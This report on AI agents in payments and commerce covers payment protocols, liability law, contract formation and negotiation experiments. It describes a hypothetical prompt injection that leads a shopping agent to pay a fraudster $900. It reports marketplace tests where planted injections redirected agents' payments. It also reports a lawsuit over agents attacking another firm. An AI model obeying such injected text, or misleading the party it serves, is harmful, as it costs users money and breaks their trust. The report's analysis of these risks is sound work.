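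A valid x402 payment proves that someone with the wallet's private key approved sending a specific sum to a specific address, but not who owns the wallet or whether the purchased data was any good. Sun and colleagues compared 12 systems and standards for commerce between agents and asked whether each prevented the acceptance of work that failed to meet the agreed requirements. Seven did so only under additional assumptions, and five, including AP2 and x402, did not. This criticism is slightly unfair to AP2, because card terminals don't check the goods either, but card buyers can seek a chargeback afterwards. With x402, only the recipient can send the money back.

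This matters little for a single one-cent payment, which no one would spend ten minutes disputing, but it matters more when an agent gets stuck in a loop and repeats the purchase all day. A total budget limits the loss, as it does with a stolen key, and the wallet's balance can serve as that budget if the user puts in no more than they can afford to lose.

x402 payments are already possible on public blockchains, where anyone can count them, but the count includes people who pay themselves to look busy. The scarcity of proofs of payment in the agent registries is a weak hint that real trade is small.

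| Method | What a valid payment proves | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 mandates | The user approved certain limits, and the purchase fits them | Depends on the card or account that supplies the money |
| Card network's agent token | The cardholder enrolled this agent | The cardholder's bank, under chargeback rules |
| x402 | The holder of the wallet's key approved this sum and recipient | Only the recipient, voluntarily |

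### The wrong jacket and the $900 payment

Suppose Marta's agent, which has a $200 limit, buys a $180 jacket that isn't waterproof. Another user, Ben, also set a $200 limit, but only by typing it into the chat, and his agent has his full payment details. While comparing laptops, Ben's agent reads a web page containing a prompt injection, which is text planted so that the agent follows it as an instruction, and pays $900 to a fraudster. The payment goes through because Ben gave the limit only to the agent, which the fraudster has manipulated. It would have failed if the limit had been in a mandate or a bank setting that someone checked.

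#### Debit cards and bank transfers in the United States

Regulation E, which implements a 1978 law on electronic transfers, limits consumers' losses from unauthorised payments. According to the Consumer Bankers Association's summary, a consumer loses at most $50 if they report the payment within two days of discovering it and $500 if they report it within 60 days, with no cap after that. The bank must prove that a payment was authorised.

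Marta gets nothing under this rule because she let the agent spend up to $200 and it spent $180. She could argue that she permitted it to buy only a waterproof jacket, but that would not help her much, because a consumer who gives someone payment access generally bears the loss when that person goes beyond the consumer's instructions. Unless the shop takes the jacket back, she loses the $180.

Ben's case depends on who made the payment, and there are at least three possible answers.

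- The agent is Ben's tool, so Ben paid. An appeals court took this view of Perplexity's shopping assistant, though under an anti-hacking law. Ben loses $900.
- The agent's provider is someone to whom Ben gave access, and it exceeded his instructions. Ben again loses $900, since he hadn't told his bank to stop accepting its payments.
- The fraudster made the payment, using access obtained by fraud. It was then unauthorised, and if Ben reports it within two days his bank bears at least $850.

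According to the association's paper, it is unclear at best how these rules apply to AI agents. The third reading seems the fairest description of what happened, but the exception for fraud was written for stolen cards and tricked cardholders. Here the fraudster deceived software that Ben had deliberately given access.

#### US credit cards and the networks' rules

For credit cards, Regulation Z caps a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use at $50, and the big networks promise to reduce it to zero. Both protections cover only unauthorised payments. Regulation Z counts a payment as authorised if the person making it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and an agent holding Ben's card details may well look authorised to a shop.

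If the fraudster sends nothing, Ben can seek a chargeback for non-delivery, whoever authorised the payment. The seller then owes the money, and if the seller has vanished, its bank usually bears the loss. If the fraudster did deliver something, such as a worthless subscription, Ben again has to argue about whether the payment was authorised.

Marta's jacket matches its description, so a dispute about the goods should fail, but she might win anyway. The association notes that chargebacks cost the cardholder's bank little and the shop a lot, so the bank has little incentive to resist a doubtful claim. A signed mandate would help the shop in this dispute.

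#### The new EU rules

The EU's Payment Services Regulation isn't yet in force. Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that member governments adopted their position on the text by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, and that Parliament has yet to hold its second reading. Until the regulation applies, the older payment directive governs agents' payments. The law firm Osborne Clarke expects disputes under the directive to depend on whether the user authorised the payee, the amount and the timing, and whether the user can prove that they did or didn't. Marta hadn't approved the exact payee, amount or timing.

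The agreed text, published by the European Parliament (2026), lets a payer consent in any form they have agreed with their payment company, so their contract could allow open mandates. Marta's purchase would then be authorised. She can probably still get her money back, because separate EU consumer law generally allows people to return online purchases within 14 days.

Ben would be better off than in the United States. Under the new text, a payment isn't authorised if it was "initiated or modified by a third party" without the user's consent. The clause's example is stolen credentials, but its wording also fits prompt injection fairly well. The bank would have to refund Ben by the end of the next business day, and a record of his correct login would not necessarily prove that he had authorised the payment. If the bank had good reason to suspect gross negligence or fraud, it would have 15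 business days to investigate.

Ben could still lose if he is found to have been grossly negligent. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard observes that such rules were designed around human behaviour. The agreed text gives leaving security codes in the open beside the card as an example of carelessness, but it doesn't address giving them to an agent. It tells banks to consider how new and complex the fraud was and whether they had given the customer clear warnings. Both factors would help an early victim of prompt injection more than a later one.

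The text also requires payment companies to let customers set spending limits and to refuse orders that exceed them. When someone raises a limit remotely, the increase takes effect only after four hours, and the customer gets an immediate notice. This protection may suit agents better than its drafters intended. If an agent were tricked into raising Ben's limit to $900, Ben would get an alert on his phone four hours before the new limit took effect. Customers can switch the delay off, however, and those who find it annoying probably will.

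#### Who ends up paying

| How the agent paid | Marta's $180 jacket | Ben's $900 payment |
|---|---|---|
| US debit card or bank transfer, under Regulation E | Marta | Unclear: Ben, or mostly his bank |
| US credit card | Marta, unless the shop misdescribed the jacket | The seller or its bank if nothing arrived; otherwise unclear |
| EU card or bank transfer, under the agreed text | Marta, unless she returns it | Probably Ben's bank, unless he was grossly negligent |
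| Stablecoin through x402 | Marta | Ben |

The table omits the agent's provider, although the provider is the party best able to make the agent resist prompt injection. Payment law mostly divides losses among customers, banks and shops. Claims against the provider fall under contract and tort law, which the next section covers. In the EU, if the provider counts as a payment initiation service, a regulated business that starts payments from customers' bank accounts, it would have to compensate the bank for unauthorised payments for which the provider was liable. The law firm Ashurst treats it as an open question whether providers of such agents need authorisation as payment initiation services.

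British lawyers have suggested other ways to divide the loss. Pinsent Masons proposes asking first whether the user authorised the agent, for instance by giving it a £100 budget, and then whether each payment stayed within that authority. This would settle Ben's case if somebody could prove what limit he typed. Freshfields (2026) instead draws on Britain's rules for customers tricked into sending money, under which the sending and receiving banks share most refunds equally, up to £85,000. Banks would then refund victims quickly, without anyone having to decide who was at fault, but they would be covering mistakes made by software they neither chose nor supervised.

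### Banks' view of their own controls

Banks largely agree that their controls don't suit AI agents. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports that two industry leaders told a banking conference in June that fraud and identity checks weren't built for software acting as the customer. Customers will complain to their bank about a payment made by a third party's agent, because the bank is easier to contact. But the Consumer Bankers Association says the bank may be unable to see what the agent did or why, so it can't tell whether the agent was compromised or explain the payment.

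The association has an interest here, since its members would have to pay if "unauthorised" were read broadly and would lose business to payment systems that bypass them. But its paper also states plainly that the current rules may leave consumers to bear the losses, which doesn't obviously help a banking lobby. The paper relies on the opinions of symposium participants and includes no count of failed or disputed agent payments.

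### An agent managing a bank's cash

Experiments with agents inside banks are more encouraging. Aldasoro and Desai, economists at the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of Canada, tested whether a general-purpose AI model could help a bank's cash manager. Banks send each other large payments through systems that settle each one individually and immediately. A cash manager must keep enough money available for urgent payments, but holding idle money and delaying payments are both expensive.

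In each experiment, a prompt gave the agent the cash on hand, the payments waiting, the chance of an urgent request and the chance of money coming in. The agent, which had no special training for the job, decided which payments to send, delay or split. In some versions it also recommended how much money to set aside at the start of the day. Aldasoro and Desai then varied the probabilities, amounts and wording.

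When cash was short and an urgent payment might come up, the agent usually delayed small routine payments, as a careful manager would. When it expected money to arrive later, it set aside less at the start. In a simulation with a longer list of tasks, it referred unusual or possibly fraudulent instructions to a person. In more complicated situations, its choices remained sensible but varied somewhat between runs.

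The agent kept delaying routine payments even when an urgent one was very unlikely. This may have been right. If a delay costs $100 and missing an urgent payment costs $50,000, delaying makes sense when the chance of an urgent payment is above 0.2 per cent. But an agent that ignored the odds would have behaved the same way, so the result does not show whether the agent took them into account.

The experiments tested advice in invented situations, with one bank and no attacker misleading the agent. Real banks depend on one another's payments for incoming cash, so if every bank's agent waits, payments can stop across the whole system. Aldasoro and Desai recommend simulating many agents together before any wide deployment, and keeping people in charge of approval until then. Their results are decent evidence that a model can follow good practice in managing cash, but they provide very little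 evidence about whether Ben's agent can resist a malicious web page.

### The case that existing payment law is enough

Some participants in the association's symposium thought new laws would be premature, and the paper concludes that immediate changes may be unnecessary. History gives this view some support. Congress passed the law behind Regulation E when electronic payments were as new as agents' payments are now, and its general rules survived the arrival of online shopping and phone payments. The card networks then went further than the law required, because people who feared losing money wouldn't use cards. They could do the same for agents by ruling that any payment outside a signed mandate is unauthorised. This would need no new legislation, and the networks already have authority over the banks and shops that would have to comply.

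This argument is convincing for ordinary card purchases. Marta's case needs no new payment law, since the law is clear and the remedy is a better-written mandate or a generous returns policy. Ben's case is harder because the existing rules support several answers. Courts could choose between them, but few people will sue over $900, and many providers' contracts require private arbitration, which sets no precedents for later cases.

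Foveal Risk Advisory's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a consultant's submission to the Financial Stability Board, argues that card companies' protections can't help once an agent pays some other way. An agent told to find the lowest price might choose a stablecoin payment because it saves the shop the card fee, and its user might learn only later that the payment came with no right to a refund. It is an open question whether Regulation E covers cryptocurrency payments. So the case for relying on existing law is strongest if agents keep using cards, but x402 exists largely to let them pay without cards.

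### Judging whether payments are ready

To test whether the law is clear enough, a regulator could send Marta's and Ben's case files to dispute staff at twenty banks in the same country. If it is, at least nineteen should divide each loss the same way and within the legal deadline. US banks would probably agree about Marta's case but disagree about Ben's.

Banks could all agree on a bad answer, so the regulator would also need to stage some payments. The following thresholds are illustrative.

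- In 1,000 attempts to exceed a user's recorded limit, including several small purchases that break it only in total, no more than one payment goes through.
- For 99 of 100 disputed purchases, the bank can obtain the limits the user approved and the offer the shop made within two days, without the cooperation of the agent's provider.
- Banks refuse honest agents' payments no more often than honest people's, and fraud losses per dollar spent don't rise.
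- When a faulty agent generates ten times the usual number of disputes in a week, customers still get their refunds on time.
- Before an agent first uses a payment method that nobody can reverse, its user has approved that method and a maximum total loss.

Card payments with an agent token and a signed mandate have a reasonable chance of meeting the first two standards if someone adds up the small purchases. Meeting the fourth depends on how many disputes a bank can handle without a person reading each one, and the Consumer Bankers Association doubts that present systems could cope.

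## Deciding who is bound and who pays when an agent errs

Payment rules divide the loss from a bad payment, but they don't settle whether a deal made by an agent binds anyone, or who compensates a company harmed by an agent's mistake. Contract law handles binding promises fairly well. The law on compensation is much less ready, especially when the harmed company never dealt with whoever built the agent.

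### Contracts that no person reviewed

US law has recognised contracts between computer programs for about a quarter of a century. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, and New York has a similar statute. Under Massachusetts's version of UETA's section 14 (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*), two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions".

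The E-SIGN Act, a federal law of 2000, protects such a contract from challenge only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound" (U.S. Code, 2004), but it doesn't explain when that is so. UETA's drafters addressed this by treating a program as a tool and holding whoever uses it responsible for the results. They also foresaw that programs might one day learn and act on their own, and left courts free to reinterpret the definition if that happened.

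UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It has no legal force until a country enacts it. Under the model law, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated action. If they don't, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". UNCITRAL's guide suggests identifying that person by looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Users can't avoid attribution just because the outcome surprised them. But attribution only identifies the person behind the action, and national law determines what that person owes.

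Suppose an agent that usually orders 400 bearings for Alder, a pump maker, one day orders 40,000. UETA's main rule on errors is little help to Alder, because it protects individuals who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's program, not companies whose own program errs. Other questions about the deal are left to ordinary contract law, which releases a mistaken buyer mainly when the seller had reason to know of the mistake. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7014. Automated transaction contracts* confirms that ordinary contract law determines the terms.

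The Model Law has an optional article on unexpected actions that works in a similar way. The seller can't rely on the order if Alder could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that Alder didn't expect it. A seller that had filled a dozen orders for 400 bearings should have known, but a new seller might have had no reason to know. The article is optional because UNCITRAL assumed that existing law could handle such mistakes.

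It's harder to say what the seller "knew" if the seller was also using software. Singapore's highest court faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate. The majority asked what the programmer had known when writing the program that profited, found no intention to exploit a mistake, and held that the exchange should not have cancelled the trades. That reasoning suits a program with fixed rules, but a language model may propose a price that no programmer chose. UNCITRAL considered a general rule about states of mind but left the matter to judges.

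### Actual and apparent authority

Agency law determines whether a deal made by a human representative binds the principal. Actual authority covers what the principal told the representative to do and what the representative reasonably took that to include. Apparent authority depends on what the principal led others to believe. If Alder gives an employee the title of purchasing manager and a private limit of €10,000, a supplier who doesn't know about the limit can usually hold Alder to an order for €15,000.

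AI agents fit these rules imperfectly. Agency is a relationship between persons who consent to it, as *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains, and software can't consent. Actual authority depends partly on what the representative reasonably understood, which is hard to establish for a model told to "keep the factory supplied". An employee who exceeds their authority is often personally liable to the supplier, but an AI agent has no assets to pay with.

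Apparent authority raises a different problem when the supplier's agent handles the order, because the supplier may have had no belief about the limit. Signed delegations like the one in Ines's hotel booking would help, because a supplier whose software received a signed limit of €10,000 could hardly argue that a €15,000 order looked authorised.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, notes that the standard US summary of agency law excludes computer programs as principals or agents. Legal scholars disagree about whether it should. Kolt suggests their views could be reconciled by treating agency as a matter of degree, so that the case for applying agency law grows with the software's autonomy. Treating the agent as a tool, as a US appeals court did with Perplexity's shopping assistant in August, avoids these questions, but it leaves users responsible for even very strange errors unless the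 law of mistake protects them.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Moffatt bought two flights, but Air Canada refused the refund because its policy excluded trips already taken. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

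The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been careless, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance caused a loss. Air Canada denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot. The tribunal understood this as an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found Air Canada responsible for what the chatbot told people because the chatbot was part of the website. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason for customers to check one part of the site against another.

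Moffatt v. Air Canada was an easy case in several respects. The chatbot was on Air Canada's own site, so it was clear which company was responsible, and the airline never produced the contract terms it relied on. Moffatt was also a consumer, whereas a company whose agent can check a supplier's records in a second may struggle to show that it was reasonable not to check them.

### A wrong delivery date

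Alder's agent asks the agent of a broker, Brook, when a supplier can deliver 400 bearings. Castle, a software company, configured and hosts Brook's agent, using a model that Dray trained. Brook is therefore the agent's user, Castle its deployer and Dray its developer. The supplier's system shows 21 May, but Brook's agent answers 12 May. Alder's agent relies on this and cancels a more expensive order elsewhere. Alder runs out of bearings on 14 May and loses €200,000 in profit while its factory stands idle for a week.

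| Defendant | Claim | What Alder must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brook (user) | Breach of contract | Brook promised 12 May, and the loss was foreseeable | Terms that call dates estimates or exclude lost profits |
| Brook (user) | Negligent misrepresentation | The same five things as Moffatt | Alder's agent could have checked with the supplier |
| Castle (deployer) | Negligence | Castle had a duty to protect Alder from financial loss, and careless configuration caused the error | Alder and Castle never dealt with each other |
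| Dray (developer) | Negligence or product liability | Dray had such a duty, or the model was defective, and the model caused the error | These claims rarely cover a company's lost profits |

The contract claim is Alder's best because it doesn't require proof of carelessness. It could still fail if Brook had no reason to foresee the loss. In *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case of 1854, a carrier delayed the delivery of a broken mill shaft and the mill stood idle. The court refused to award the miller's lost profits because the carrier had no reason to know that the delay would keep the mill closed. Alder would do better if its agent had told Brook's agent when the bearings would run out, but a court would then have to decide whether information read only by Brook's software counts as Brook's knowledge.

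Castle and Dray are harder to hold liable. Courts in the United States and England usually reject claims between strangers for purely financial loss, partly because one error can cost an almost unlimited number of people money. If the agent had instead given a wrong temperature and a worker had been burned, both companies would face a much more serious claim. The EU's new product liability directive applies to software, including AI, put on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, and it does not cover purely financial loss.

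Alder will therefore probably sue Brook, which will try to recover the money from Castle. If their contract caps Castle's liability at a year's fees and Brook pays €500 a month, Brook recovers €6,000 and bears the other €194,000. This gives Brook good reason to limit what its agent can promise. But Dray pays nothing, even though it might be able to fix the fault for every broker at once.

### Harm with many contributors

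Suppose Brook's agent gets one date in 200 wrong. Alder's expert repeats the enquiry 100 times and gets the right date every time. This proves little, because an agent with that error rate would pass the same test about 61 per cent of the time (0.995^100). Alder needs the original log, the data the agent retrieved, Castle's instructions and the exact version of the model. Different companies hold these records, and Dray may have replaced the model since.

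The records may show that several people and companies contributed to the loss. The supplier might have displayed the date confusingly, Castle might have configured the agent to answer without checking, and Alder's agent might have skipped a check of its own. If any one of these had gone differently, the factory would have kept running. In some legal systems Alder can collect everything from one wrongdoer, which then pursues the others for their shares, and a court can reduce the damages if Alder was careless. But the parties have to prove each contribution. If a missing gasket would have kept the factory closed until 18 May anyway, the wrong date caused only three of the seven lost days.

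An error doesn't prove carelessness, since human clerks also misread dates. Alder has a better argument if somebody omitted a cheap check. Suppose that comparing each answer with the supplier's record costs one cent and would catch the error, and that a wrong date costs a customer €40 on average. Each check then prevents 20 cents of expected harm. US courts have compared the cost of a precaution with the expected harm since a 1947 case about a runaway barge, and the same comparison works for an AI agent.

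### Remedies tested on the delivery case

#### Strict liability

Under strict liability, Alder would not have to prove that anyone was careless. According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), the legal scholar Anat Lior argues for strict liability by extending the rule that makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. Lior would put much of the burden on manufacturers, but accepts that the developer and the deployer may both be principals and share liability.

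Strict liability would end the argument over whether one error in 200 is careless, but Dray still might not have to pay, because a separate rule limits claims for purely financial loss. If lawmakers removed that limit too, Dray could face claims from Alder's customers, and from those customers' own customers. Hadfield and Koh point out that few legal systems hold people liable for events they could not foresee or avoid, and that even strict product liability has acquired exceptions. Strict liability seems most useful for physical injuries, where the number of victims is naturally limited.

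#### Compulsory insurance

A court judgment is of little use to Alder if Brook can't pay it. Most countries require drivers to carry insurance for this reason, and they could require the same of people who use agents. An insurer can also charge more to cover agents that make frequent mistakes, which gives users a reason to choose better ones.

AI agents would be harder to insure than drivers because their errors can coincide. If 10,000 brokers each have a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a €200,000 loss, claims average €20 million a year, or €2,000 per broker. If the errors are independent, the total will rarely exceed €26 million. But if all the brokers use Dray's model and, once a century, a faulty update makes them all cause losses in the same year, the average is unchanged but the bill for that year is €2 billion. Insurers could cap their payouts, but victims would then go unpaid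 in the year they most needed the cover. Governments might have to cover extreme losses, as some do for nuclear accidents.

#### Registration

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that governments need both rules and systems for producing and applying them. Hadfield's examples include registering the most advanced models, registering and identifying agents, and creating "regulatory markets", in which governments license private regulators and companies buy their services. Hadfield and Koh consider requiring every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a legally accountable person or company.

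Proposals for registering agents differ in what they record and how they encourage people to comply. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Kolt has surveyed identifiers that are comparable to business registrations and would also link each agent to documents defining its authority. The same work describes a tiered scheme from the legal scholar Kevin Werbach, in which a basic entry would give the agent an identifier. A fuller entry would record the agent's function, responsible deployer, access to data and degree of autonomy, and would give the deployer legal protections in return.

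Arbel and colleagues rely more on compulsion. Agents that take economically significant actions would have to be registered as an "A-corp", a company-like legal entity, and businesses would have to check their credentials. A business that failed to check could share liability for harm the agent caused. A lighter version would cover only riskier fields such as finance and healthcare.

Registration would hardly help Alder, which already knows it dealt with Brook, but it would help a lot if Brook were an anonymous operator that had vanished. A public record of the agent's authority could also prevent disputes about what a supplier was entitled to believe. However, a duty to check credentials would add work to every transaction, and Alder might become liable if it failed to check them.

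The EU already requires registration for a narrow class of high-risk AI systems, which would not normally include a broker's purchasing agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the EU's AI Act predates the widespread use of agents and is poorly suited to dealing with their failures.

#### Agents designed to obey the law

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, argue for using law to guide how AI systems behave. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) proposes adding lessons from agency law to the training that shapes an agent's conduct, so that an agent might learn, for example, to disclose important facts to its principal and stay within its authority. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* similarly uses the law on human agents to identify harms that designers should prevent, rather than applying that law directly to software.

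Training of this kind might have prevented the loss if Brook's agent invented the date to win the order, but not if it misread the date, because the false statement would then have been unintentional. The law also uses words such as "reasonable", whose meaning courts often settle only after a dispute. Law-abiding agents would commit fewer wrongs, but the victims of the remaining ones would still need someone to pay.

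#### Limited legal personality

Agents could instead become legal persons for limited purposes, as companies are. Hadfield and Koh explain that such agents would have to be able to sue and be sued, and would need assets in their own names that a court could seize. Alder could then sue Brook's agent directly.

That would be worth little if the agent owned €5,000. Brook could also use the agent's separate status to protect its own money, much as people use shell companies. A law could require each agent to hold enough money or insurance to cover the harm it might cause, but compulsory insurance could cover that harm without legal personality. The case for legal personality is stronger where an agent keeps operating and owning assets after its operator has disappeared.

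### The case for letting courts extend existing law

Courts have long applied old rules to new machines. Sookman calls *Moffatt v. Air Canada* an incremental development of earlier law on automated tools. On this view, a new statute would probably lock in today's idea of an AI agent, while judges can adjust as disputes arise. A special regime could also make Alder's rights depend on whether a clerk or a program misread the date, which would be an odd result. UNCITRAL generally tries to avoid treating the two differently.

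Two US cases show judges extending liability to software companies. In a discrimination case against Workday, which sells recruitment software, a federal judge in California held in 2024 that the company could be the legal agent of employers that delegated hiring decisions to it. In 2025 the judge let the age-discrimination claims proceed on behalf of a large group of applicants. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot over a teenager's death. Both decisions came before trial, and the Florida case ended in a settlement, but they suggest that software companies can't count on courts to treat the customer as the only possible defendant.

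Companies can also adapt through contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) sets out model terms drafted for the European Law Institute, which has not yet approved them. Alder and Brook could use such terms to agree in advance who bears the loss from a wrong date.

This argument is persuasive for disputes between companies that have a contract and enough money at stake to sue. It is weaker for small losses like Ben's $900, which seldom lead to a court ruling. Judges also can't easily set up a register or require every user to buy insurance, though they can extend a duty of care.

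### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack by its agents on another AI company. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). If the state proves this, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that its agents' behaviour was too surprising for anyone to be held responsible.

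The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights shared by a community. OpenAI replied that the state appears to be singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An industry-wide problem isn't necessarily an excuse. In a 1932 shipping case, a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying radios even though few tugs had them. But that case concerned safety at sea, and neither of California's claims is an ordinary negligence claim.

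California wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of improperly obtained money and the surrender of related profits. It also seeks $2,500 for each proven violation by each of two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total depends on what counts as one violation. It would be about $400,000 if a court counted the 80 or so incidents alleged in the complaint, about $3.5 million if it counted the roughly 700 agents said to have joined the attack, and $5 billion if it counted each customer misled about safety and there were a million of them.

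Even a complete victory for the state would leave much of the law on developers' liability unsettled. OpenAI was developing, deploying and using the agents itself, so the court won't have to divide responsibility along a chain like the one from Brook to Dray. The state also doesn't have to prove an injured company's lost profits. A court would face those questions more directly in a private claim by a company in Alder's position.

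### Measuring whether liability rules work

A government could test whether victims get paid by running the delivery case as a drill and following a sample of real claims. The thresholds in the table are illustrative.

| Check | Likely result in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Of 20 commercial lawyers given the delivery file, 18 name the same company as liable and estimate damages within 20 per cent of one another | Most would name Brook, but their estimates would probably differ widely |
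| Claimants obtain the logs, instructions and model version within 30 days | Unlikely when several companies hold the records |
| Of 100 claimants who win compensation, 95 receive all of it | Doubtful while users need no insurance |
| Pursuing a €20,000 claim costs less than €4,000 | Unlikely if the claimant needs an expert to examine the model |
| Developers bear part of the loss from faults they knew about and could have fixed cheaply | Possible for physical injuries, unlikely for lost profits |

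Standard contract terms could improve the first two results quickly, because a broker can promise to keep its logs and pay a fixed sum for each day of delay. A company with no contract would still have to rely on general law.

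## Designing markets in which agents bargain

An agent can act within its authority and make a binding contract that is still a bad deal for the person it represents. In tests, AI agents find good offers at little expense, but they also tend to accept the first offer they receive, lose money to stronger agents, and keep prices high when selling.

### What cheap search could save

Suppose Jonas needs his boiler repaired, and local firms' prices are spread evenly between €400 and €600. If he collects *n* quotes, the lowest will on average be

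€400 + €200/(*n* + 1).

Each quote takes about €8 of the buyer's time. The fourth quote lowers the expected price by €10 and a fifth would lower it by less than €7, so he stops at four and expects to pay €440. An agent that can get a quote for 5 cents should get 62 quotes, which lowers the expected price to €403.

Agents can ask about details a listing leaves out, such as whether a firm can come on a Sunday. Hadfield and Koh expect easier search to make sellers compete harder, which could lower prices even for people who shop without an agent.

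The saving depends on the agent knowing what its user wants. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Annie Liang in which an AI stand-in searches an unlimited pool of possible partners but represents its user slightly inaccurately. When a good match depends on enough characteristics, the user does better by meeting just two candidates in person. On this reasoning, agents are better suited to arranging boiler repairs than to finding flatmates.

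The saving also disappears if the agent doesn't compare the quotes. An agent that accepts the first quote it receives will pay €500 on average, more than Jonas would have paid by himself.

### Which offers agents accept

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a simulated market to test this kind of shopping. Each customer had an assistant agent, and each restaurant or building contractor had a service agent. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with live music, and the assistant had to find a suitable business, question its agent, compare proposals and pay. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, minus what the customer paid, and any other purchase was worth nothing.

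GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the assistants received the three best-matching businesses at the start. Even when the assistants had to search for themselves, the leading companies' models did better than a shopper who picks the cheapest matching menu without checking for live music.

When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned.

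The order of replies mattered even more. Assistants chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses would then gain more from replying quickly than from improving their service. The losses from longer search results suggest that choosing the first proposal costs customers money when proposals differ. The percentages alone don't prove this, because taking the first of three equally good proposals is sensible.

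Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, including invented awards, false warnings about rivals, and prompt injections. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable to several of these tactics, and prompt injections often led them to send all their payments to the manipulative business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all the tactics. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted ordinary persuasion but sometimes obeyed a fake emergency notice.

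Even honest listings can benefit from a model's quirks. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had agents shop in a mock online store and changed one feature at a time to see what caused their choices. The agents preferred lower prices and better ratings, as people do, but the strength of these preferences varied a lot between models. They also favoured certain positions on the page and products that the store endorsed, and avoided products labelled as sponsored. If half of a shop's customers use the same assistant, an update to the assistant's model could therefore change the shop's sales overnight, even if the products stay the same.

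### Two assistants and one room

Many deals have no listed price. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date, until one gives way and the other compensates it. Suppose assistant A holds a provisional booking for a room that assistant B wants. A's user would lose 20 points of satisfaction by moving to another hotel, while B's user would gain 55 by getting the room. At a price of *p* points, A's side gains *p* − 20 and B's side gains 55 − *p*, so any price between 20 and 55 leaves both better off. The total gain is 35 at any price, so bargaining over the price only determines how the two sides divide it.

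| What happens | Price | A's side gains | B's side gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally able agents split the gain | 37.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| A stronger agent wins 80% of it for A | 48 | 28 | 7 |
| A stronger agent wins 80% of it for B | 27 | 7 | 28 |
| Both hold out for 70% | No deal | 0 | 0 |

The person who values the room more gets it in each of the first three cases, so an economist would call all three outcomes efficient. But a user whose weaker agent keeps accepting 7 points instead of 17.5 might still want a different arrangement.

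Paying agents to give way also creates a problem, because an operator could reserve rooms it doesn't want and sell the bookings. British resellers profited from driving test slots this way.

#### How much a stronger agent gains

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured such differences by having nine AI models haggle over 50 real products, including phones, cars and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget. Each pair of models bargained over each product at five different budgets, with at most 30 rounds to agree each time.

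To estimate what a weak agent costs its user, Zhu and colleagues compared 39 cases in which every pairing they examined reached a deal. When a weaker model bought from DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest bargainers, it paid up to about 2 per cent more than DeepSeek-R1 did when buying from a copy of itself. When a weaker model was the seller, it accepted a price 9.5 per cent lower on average, and its profit fell by a larger percentage. If a car costs the dealer 80 per cent of its selling price, a 9.5 per cent lower price removes nearly half the profit.

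Zhu and colleagues worry most about consumers whose small models face big merchants' large ones, but their results give at least as much reason to worry about small sellers. Changing the buyer's model altered the average discount by only 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model altered it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

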